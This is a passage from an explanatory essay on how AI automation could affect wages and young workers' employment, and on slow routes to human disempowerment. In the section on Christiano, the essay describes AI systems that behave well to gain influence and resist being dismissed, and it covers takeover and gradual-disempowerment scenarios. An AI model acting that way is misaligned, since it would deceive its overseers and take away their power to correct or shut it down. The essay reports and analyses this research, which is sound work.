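*L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital, including education, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour adds about a quarter of a percent to output. Because the equation multiplies the inputs, more computers make each worker more valuable. A machine that raises the value of human work is a *complement* to it, and a machine that lowers its value is a *substitute*. Hanson adds substitutes by splitting labour into *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do the same work.

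At first, a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one and *U* is zero. The wage is then α*Y*/*H*, which rises in step with output per person. Meanwhile, the price of computers keeps falling, and eventually machine workers become worth building. Investors then keep adding them until each one earns just enough to cover its owner's costs, which are the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

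wage = *P* × (*i* + *d*)

Here *P* is the price of a machine worker, *i* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which the price falls. A person doing the same work can't charge more than this, for the same reason that the person in the robot example couldn't charge more than $20. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent and its price halves every two years. The wage is then about $40,000 a year. Ten years later, the machine costs about $3,100 and the wage is about $1,240.

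In Hanson's model, wages collapse while the economy booms. With numbers he considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine workers arrive and by 45 percent a year afterwards. The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, because investors can add machine workers much faster than the human population grows.

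Machines take over jobs a few at a time, so Hanson built a second version of his model in which jobs are ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the fraction *b* of jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. The human wage is then proportional to (1 − *b*) × *Y*/*H*, where *Y*/*H* is output per person. If *b* rises from 10 to 20 percent, the human share of jobs falls from 90 to 80 percent, and output per person has to rise by 12.5 percent to keep wages level. If *b* rises from 90 to 95 percent, the human share halves, and output per person has to double. Steady automation can therefore raise wages for a long time and then sharply lower them.

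How far wages eventually fall depends on the jobs that are hardest to automate. The wage here equals the rent of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between automated and human work. In the robot example, a person making B is half as productive as a robot that rents for $40, so the wage is $20. If the human advantage has a limit, the advantage at the border eventually approaches it, and wages start falling nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and grows quickly enough from one job to the next, wages could keep rising forever. Nobody knows which is true of human work. Forty years ago, few people would have guessed that writing an essay was easier to automate than folding laundry.

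The model also gives a rough speed for the middle of the transition. Hanson supposed that the human advantage is three times larger in the job at the 75th percentile than in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 percent a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. Growth of 22 percent is far outside normal experience, but the result depends more on the falling price. With growth of about 3 percent, the same formula gives about six years. If the price of machine work also fell by only 10 percent a year, it gives about 16.

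Hanson's model leaves out several things that matter to workers. It assumes that owners can build machine workers instantly and that everyone who wants work finds it at the going wage, and it does not treat raw land and energy as separate inputs. Hanson did consider services that only people can provide, since being served by a real human may confer status. If such services kept 5 percent of output for human labour, wages would eventually rise with the economy again, and the economy would double every 27 months. But he acknowledged that he had not considered new kinds of jobs. That omission matters most for comparing the model with history, because most of the farm workers' descendants found work that their ancestors did not have.

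### New tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put new work at the centre of a model they developed in a series of papers that includes *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a range of tasks, running from *N* − 1 to *N* in order of complexity. Machines do every task up to some point *I*, and people do the tasks from *I* to *N*. If each task takes an equal share of spending, the wage is:

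*W* = (*N* − *I*) × *Y*/*L*

The wage equals output per worker multiplied by the share of tasks that people still do. The wage in Hanson's second version has the same form, but here the upper end of the range of tasks can move.

Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and earn the same share of output. If output per worker is 100, the wage is 60. Machines then take over another 10 percent of tasks. If nothing else changed, this *displacement effect* would lower the wage to 50. But firms adopt machines because they are cheaper, which raises output through the *productivity effect*. Workers gain on average if output per worker rises above 120. At 130, for example, the wage is 65, while at 110 it is only 55.

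Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers can be the most worrying. A machine that does a job for 2 percent less than a worker displaces the worker just as fully as one that does it for 90 percent less, but it leaves society with hardly any savings to spend on other things that people make.

The *new-task effect* comes from a rise in *N*. When people invent work that they do better than machines, such as running an airline or designing software, the human share of tasks grows again. In the example, new tasks that restored the human share to 60 percent would lift the wage from 55 to 66. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is therefore consistent with two centuries of automation without a collapse in the demand for labour. New tasks will help workers in future only if people do them better than machines. If a machine could learn a new task as quickly as a person, it would do the task from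 the start, and the invention would raise *I* along with *N*.

Wages become harder to maintain as the share of automated tasks approaches one. If the share left to people falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, output per worker must rise tenfold to keep wages where they were. That could happen if there is always a more complex task left for people and the stock of machines grows fast enough, because workers become more valuable when they have plenty of capital to work with. But wages can fall well before the last task is automated. If automation moves faster than investors can build machines and factories, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before there is enough capital to employ them productively.

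Trammell and Korinek, two economists who study how AI could affect growth, write that full automation of production would greatly increase output but greatly reduce labour's share of it. Wages depend on the product of the two, so they may rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek find that the result depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

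Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers the end of this process, when computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of income approaches zero because output keeps growing with computing power while wages don't.

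Restrepo's result is less bleak than Hanson's, although both economists tie the wage to the cost of a machine that could do the same work. That cost falls without limit in Hanson's model, whereas in Restrepo's the economy always has another productive use for a unit of computing power, so the unit's value levels off, and so does the wage. People could then earn a steady income even though the economy's output would barely fall if they all stopped working.

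### Who owns the machines

Income that stops going to workers goes to the owners of machines, land and other capital. Hanson pointed out that people's average income could rise rapidly even as wages collapsed, if humans kept a constant fraction of capital. But most people have little of value to rent out except their labour, so their incomes could fall even as the average rose.

Suppose an economy produces 100 per person, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. After automation it produces 400 per person, of which 20 goes to wages and 380 to owners of capital. The income of someone with an average holding of capital rises from 100 to 400, while that of someone with no capital falls from 60 to 20. Someone with a tenth of the average holding falls from 64 to 58, even though the society has become four times as rich. In this example, anyone with more than about 12 percent of the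 average holding gains.

That threshold is low, so the remedy looks cheap. A government could give everyone a modest stake in the new machines, or tax the machines' output as Moravec suggested, and nobody would need to become poorer. But people must have the stake before they need it. Workers who save for retirement through shares may already be above the threshold, while a 22-year-old with student debt is well below it. The remedy also depends on people keeping enough political influence to protect their claims once they no longer earn wages.

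The models therefore differ on whether gradual displacement would make a typical worker poor, but they largely agree that the people at greatest risk are those who live mainly on wages and do work in which machines can substitute for them. Any early signs of trouble should appear among these workers.

### Two decades without a revolution

People have predicted an automation revolution many times. Scholl and Hanson looked for one in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The job features that best predicted automation fit traditional kinds of automation, and they didn't change over the twenty years. One would expect them to change if a new kind of machine had begun to take over new kinds of work. Increases in automation also didn't predict lower pay or lower employment.

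In terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's equation, the displacement effect in a typical job was either small or offset by something else. Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution came. That conclusion is too strong, because Hanson's own model predicts that automation is harmless at first and lowers wages only later. Their data also end three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they predate the machines that now cause most of the worry.

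### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence for the period since then comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They followed a fixed set of firms month by month so that changes in ADP's customer list wouldn't distort the results. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do or help with. They then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations among workers of each age.

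The first version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), released in August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. A November version raised the figure to 16 percent. The August 2026 revision used a simpler measure, with data through June on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and had grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

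Total employment among young workers fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline. The 19 percent gap therefore doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. Workers over 35 showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread displacement as their first finding.

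The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed young people in exposed jobs at a higher rate. Departures fell in both the more and less exposed occupations. Displacement through reduced hiring is hard to notice, because a graduate who would have been hired in another year receives an ordinary rejection letter, whereas a worker who loses a job knows about it and may complain to a union or a politician.

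The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic has classified samples of conversations with its Claude model by whether people hand over a task entirely or work through it with the model. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations differ) in handing tasks over. Working through tasks with the model had no such association for young workers, and went with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. This matches the distinction between substitutes and complements, although an AI system did the classifying, based on conversations with Anthropic's own product.

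Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are better at reproducing *codified knowledge*, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than *tacit knowledge*, which they acquire through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, which would explain the difference between age groups. It also raises a problem for the future, because today's experienced workers acquired their tacit knowledge in the entry-level jobs that firms are now filling less often.

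Base pay has hardly responded. This is the reverse of Hanson's model, in which wages adjust and everyone stays employed. Real employers seldom cut pay, and they find it easier to leave a position empty. ADP's base pay figures omit bonuses, overtime and shares, so they could miss some adjustment in well-paid occupations.

### Rival explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation of the original results flawed. One alternative they have argued for is that rising interest rates could have led firms to hire less. Rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before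 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know the job, so a firm whose staff work at home may gain less from hiring them. Jobs that people can do at home are often ones that a language model can help with, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP records, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do remotely, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists.

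The disagreement seems to come largely from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and they identified junior workers by role instead of age. Payrolls are better evidence of who has a job, but ADP's customers aren't a random sample of employers. Neither study can establish causation. The two causes may work together, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

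Education weakens the AI explanation more than either of these does. Adjusting for the share of each occupation's workers who have a college degree halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If something unrelated to AI has hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point gap is closer to the truth. But language models may be good at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

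The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already in relative decline before ChatGPT. About 13 points of the 30-point relative decline since the 2020 peak only reversed that boom. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and the earlier ones probably had other causes.

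The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of the difference. The decline in white-collar industries is therefore probably real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country. Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was responsible.

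### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, new graduates should have trouble finding work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show.

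Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks, and discouraged graduates might well be among them. Including these people raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations with more remote work, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler.

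These results are compatible with ADP's. A graduate who wanted to write software but ends up managing a restaurant counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but does not appear in an exposed occupation in the payroll data. The survey also reaches relatively few young graduates each month, so it could miss a modest increase. Still, it makes it much less likely that AI has already left large numbers of graduates without any work.

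### Evidence from other countries

The French results look most like the American ones. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Bertheau (2026), in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?*, puts the fall for people aged 21 to 29 at 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, as in the United States. Firms that reported heavy use of AI had about the same total employment as other firms.

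In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Over the same period, total employment rose by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), which reported these numbers, also described a contrary result from Eurofound, an EU agency. Across the 27 member countries, the share of newly hired young people who went into occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025. But Eurofound looked at people aged 15 to 29, a much wider group than the Americans in their early twenties, so its averages could easily hide an effect on first jobs after university.

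Canadian hiring data contradict the pattern more directly. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The monthly hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs most open to replacement by AI. If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggled to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to trade disputes, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing explanations.

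### The pace so far

At the end of 2026, American workers as a whole still showed little sign of mass displacement. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4 percent (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). It fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because of retirements and reduced immigration. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969 (Marketplace, *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow*, 2026). Job openings rose to nearly 7.4 million, the most in over two years, and most were in white-collar sectors (Missoula Current, *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market*).

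The Los Angeles Times reported that investment in AI had also increased blue-collar hiring, with factories adding 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms 8,000. But Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced layoffs, told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had at least hinted at AI as a reason for large job cuts. Until then, most companies that blamed AI had been in technology, not consumer goods or insurance. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, since investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about falling sales.

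In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the declines in young workers' employment in exposed occupations had deepened, and that there were faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of women in their early twenties fell by 5.4 percent over the latest year, compared with an average of 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared. But their employment also fell in the least exposed fifth, by 3.6 percent, after growing by an average of 1.3 percent a year, and that drop is hard to attribute to AI.

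In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7 percent of jobs in 2022. A little over half of those jobs, or about 4 percent of all jobs, were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Growth in those jobs fell 21 percentage points behind growth in the less exposed ones. By a rough calculation, that gap equals about 0.9 percent of total employment over three and a half years, or a quarter of a percent a year. This may overstate AI's effect, because it attributes the whole gap to AI and assumes that nobody who missed an exposed job found another one. However, it also leaves out any effect AI had on all occupations equally.

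The evidence so far suggests that displacement takes years to decades and mostly affects people starting their careers. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030, the slow end of Amodei's prediction, would require a sharp acceleration. The gap among young workers grew by 4 percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that rate it would reach 50 percent in about 2033, and the gap overstates the number of jobs lost.

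Linear extrapolation is a poor guide to displacement, however. In Hanson's model, wages rise and then fall with little warning, and machines' share of jobs can take 4 years or 16 to grow from a quarter to three-quarters, depending on how quickly machine work gets cheaper. Historical trends led Hanson to a median guess that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. It has not, but a late start would not make the transition slow. If displacement were about to speed up, firms would probably start dismissing experienced workers as well as turning away new ones, and pay in exposed occupations would begin to fall. Neither had happened on a large scale by the end of 2026.

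## When slow displacement becomes permanent loss

Machines have so far taken over human work slowly enough for people to notice and respond, but the slow pace is reassuring only while people can still change course.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified disasters by how many people they would affect and how badly. People recover from an *endurable* disaster or find ways to live with the damage, while a *terminal* one kills them or permanently ruins their chances of the life they want. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The definition covers any outcome, fast or slow, that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

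Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues, but humanity never develops into the "posthuman" civilisation that Bostrom thought it could become.
- In a *shriek*, a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
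- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

In Bostrom's terms, Joy's gray goo would be a bang, and Moravec's robot economy would be a whimper if the robots that replaced us cared about nothing we value. But Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life from Earth, not humans in particular, so Moravec could accept it and still deny that the rise of his "Mind Children" was a catastrophe. A definition that covered only humans would count it as one. Bostrom also counted a permanent halt to technology as a crunch, so Joy's remedy would itself be an existential disaster if it were broad enough and lasted forever.

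*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bostrom's reason for caring now about a gradual catastrophe that might take a very long time, which is that "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" that leads inevitably to it. Suppose a government let machines own property. The harm might take a century to appear, but people could easily repeal the law only until the machines had enough wealth to defend it, which could happen decades earlier.

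### Whether there has to be a decisive moment

The philosopher Toby Ord took a different view in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as treating an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the point where humanity failed, rather than a series of events whose combined effect is bad. Read literally, this view would exclude whimpers.

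The two views are more similar than they seem if every slow decline has a point of no return. In Kaczynski's story, nobody hands over power to the machines, but there could still be a last year when people could switch them off and survive. Ord could call that year decisive even if nobody noticed anything unusual at the time.

Some declines may become permanent without any single year deciding the outcome. Suppose that the chance of reversing a change falls steadily from 95 percent to 5 percent over thirty years, and that failing to reverse it would cost humanity its whole future. Each year's drop of three percentage points does as much expected harm as a sudden event with a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, but a person who looked only for decisive events would overlook it.

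Kasirzadeh cites a passage in which Ord contrasts nuclear war, a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, a gradual process resulting from the combined choices of everyone in the world. She complains that nobody had applied this contrast to existential risks from AI.

### Christiano's two endings

The AI researcher Paul Christiano helped bring the slow route into discussions of AI with his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He thought an AI catastrophe would probably not match the usual picture of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains an overwhelming advantage. He added that none of his concerns were new.

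He assumed that developers would fail at *intent alignment*, which means building AI systems that try to do what their users want. The problem starts with goals that are hard to measure. Software can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can judge the results in time. There is a similar gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources. Machine learning widens these gaps by vastly increasing the number of strategies that a company or government can try in pursuit of whatever it can measure.

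People would correct these problems for a while. If a police force reduced complaints by discouraging people from making them, officials could choose a better measure. But as society became more complicated, people would also find it too hard to design good measures, and would delegate that to machines trained on measurable results. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer. Some might demand reform without knowing what to reform, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expected that people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Eventually, human reasoning about the future would be only one of many influences on what happened, and a weak one.

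He admitted that the early stages would look much like the corporate lobbying and corruption we already have. This makes the story believable but hard to test, since misleading measures are also easy to find in a society that is in no danger of losing control.

The second half of Christiano's account ends in sudden catastrophe. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well to gain more of it. Society would come to rely on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and the systems would no longer have any reason to cooperate. Christiano also feared that if people dealt promptly with every small failure, they might never get a medium-sized one to warn them. In this version, gradual displacement makes the sudden catastrophe possible, so putting off worry about the first would increase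 society's exposure to the second.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply undo the change. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, about twelve for every person alive. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers might resist being dismissed and would be powerful enough to succeed. Kaczynski had thought that dependence alone would prevent people from switching off the machines.

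### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that it could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI improved only in small steps and every system did what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people at all. People control them deliberately to some extent, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also needed people to run them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more than deliberate control to keep institutions serving people. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

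In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Most people can buy coffee because someone pays them to work, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. Even a company that seeks only profit has to make things people want and pay people to make them. If machines did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would earn more by serving whoever received it instead.

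Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Harmful beliefs have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers' communities usually disappeared with them. AI systems that wrote, circulated and read material themselves could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the stories ended up in the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models take on the same character. The example is small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, but the character now survives partly in AI models.

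States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats them badly enough may lose revenue, or find that its police refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this dependence to public education and wider political rights. Their closest existing example of a state that doesn't depend on its citizens is the *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and respond less to everyone else. AI could give a government a similar source of income and also replace the soldiers and police whose loyalty an oil state still has to buy.

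The oil states are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that people's rights depend on the need for their labour. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on people's labour also doesn't guarantee them decent treatment, since slave-owning societies depended heavily on slaves. Retired people in rich democracies keep their votes and pensions although few employers need their work, but workers have reason to protect them, because workers have retired relatives and expect to grow old themselves. A whole population without work would have no such allies. The need for human labour therefore seems to be one of several things that protect people's rights, and nobody knows how well the others would work alone.

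### How the loss could spread

Competition would make it hard for any one institution to hold back from replacing people with machines. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employers also have to obey labour laws and pay payroll taxes when they employ people, and there are few equivalents for machines. Workers and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer capable people and makes the machines more necessary. The recent fall in entry-level hiring could have the same effect.

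Institutions can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also spread harm from one to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes. Similarly, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the proceeds on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. The workers would have less money to oppose them, and a strike would no longer stop production. As the companies came to provide more of the government's revenue, the government would have less reason to side with the workers.

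Moravec's tax on robot labour would protect people from poverty, but it would also make them dependent on the government. If people stop work in protest, a government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages is in serious trouble, while one that gets only 5 percent is barely affected. A protester who lives on government payments, however, could lose their whole income. Redistribution would solve the economic problem but make people rely more on politics just as they are losing their political leverage. This isn't a reason to withhold the payments, but it suggests that their legal form matters. Owning a share in the machines, if the government couldn't easily take it away, would leave people less exposed than an allowance the government sets every year.

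In this account, gradual displacement can happen even if every AI system is perfectly obedient. A manager wants lower costs, a minister wants better public services, and a lonely person wants a patient companion, and each gets what they ask for.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but steadily lose influence over what happens. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that keep people alive.

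The step from losing influence to dying out is the least certain part of the argument. A very rich economy could feed everyone with a small fraction of its output, so disempowerment need not kill anybody. But people would depend on goodwill or on old laws they could no longer enforce. Kulveit and colleagues think even a comfortable disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends.

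The process would not have to be very slow. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He expected most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. These are personal judgements, but on that timeline many people now in their thirties would live to see the extinction.

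### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over the world. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

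Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A proposed basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake recordings have become so common that people no longer know what to believe. Governments watch their citizens closely, and badly secured household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems if the others had not already weakened it.

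Such weakening could make collapse much more likely. Suppose a shock severe enough to destroy a healthy society occurs once in 1,000 years on average. The chance of collapse over fifty years is then about 5 percent. If the society becomes so fragile that a once-in-50-years shock can destroy it, that chance rises to about 64 percent, even though shocks are no more frequent. Someone who attributed the collapse only to the final cyberattack would overlook the weakening that accounted for most of the risk.

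Kasirzadeh describes institutions that deteriorate until they fail, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may become extremely effective but stop serving people. Backup power stations and reliable news would make a collapse less likely, but they would do little to restore people's influence, because a society could be almost immune to collapse and still give its human members no say.

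Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from most of the pandemic's disruption within a few years. A permanent collapse needs something more, such as a war fought with engineered diseases. Collapse could also be permanent in Christiano's account, because the AI systems that had sought influence would still be there after the crash and people might be unable to get rid of them.

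Critics might also object that nobody can track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring bodies in each sector that share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. To deal with decisive risks, she would add central control of the most advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Central control would do little about most of the disruptions in her story.

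### People who fight back

Accounts of gradual decline tend to portray people as passive. This is the central criticism that Jedlička (2026) makes of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He accuses them of including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out feedback that might stop it. Brown and Duguid had made much the same complaint about Joy.

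Jedlička points to English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than their predecessors. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's government tightly controls the economy, so a change that began in the United States might not spread everywhere in the same form.

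Jedlička proposes the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. Fear of a disaster could lead people to prevent it, but people whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend the industry, as might people who have grown attached to AI companions. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots couldn't speak.

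The critique is partly fair. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on resistance failing almost everywhere. Its proponents do discuss resistance, but much less than the pressures to adopt AI. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly aimed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments with AI could predict and suppress unrest. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, but they help to bring society down.

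Jedlička's historical examples also partly support his opponents. The machine-breakers were quickly defeated, as he acknowledges. Industrial workers later won better conditions largely through unions and votes, and the unions were powerful because factories couldn't run without their members. The writers had the same advantage in 2023. If resistance works mainly by withholding labour, it will be most effective early on, and its past successes are weak evidence that it will work once nobody needs the labour.

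Divergence offers less protection the more growth a country gives up by limiting AI. A country that limits AI might grow by 2 percent a year. If a neighbour that starts with an economy of the same size grows by 5 percent, its economy will be about a third larger after ten years, a gap the cautious country could easily tolerate. If the neighbour grows by 45 percent, as in Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers, its economy will be about 34 times as large after ten years, and the cautious country will stay independent only if the neighbour allows it. Jedlička's argument is therefore strong as long as AI speeds up growth only modestly.

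He acknowledges that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. He also allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before an uprising interrupted them. His argument is therefore a reason to think that the slow disaster is less likely and would be less smooth, and that violent conflict might occur along the way.

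### Advisers, owners and consent

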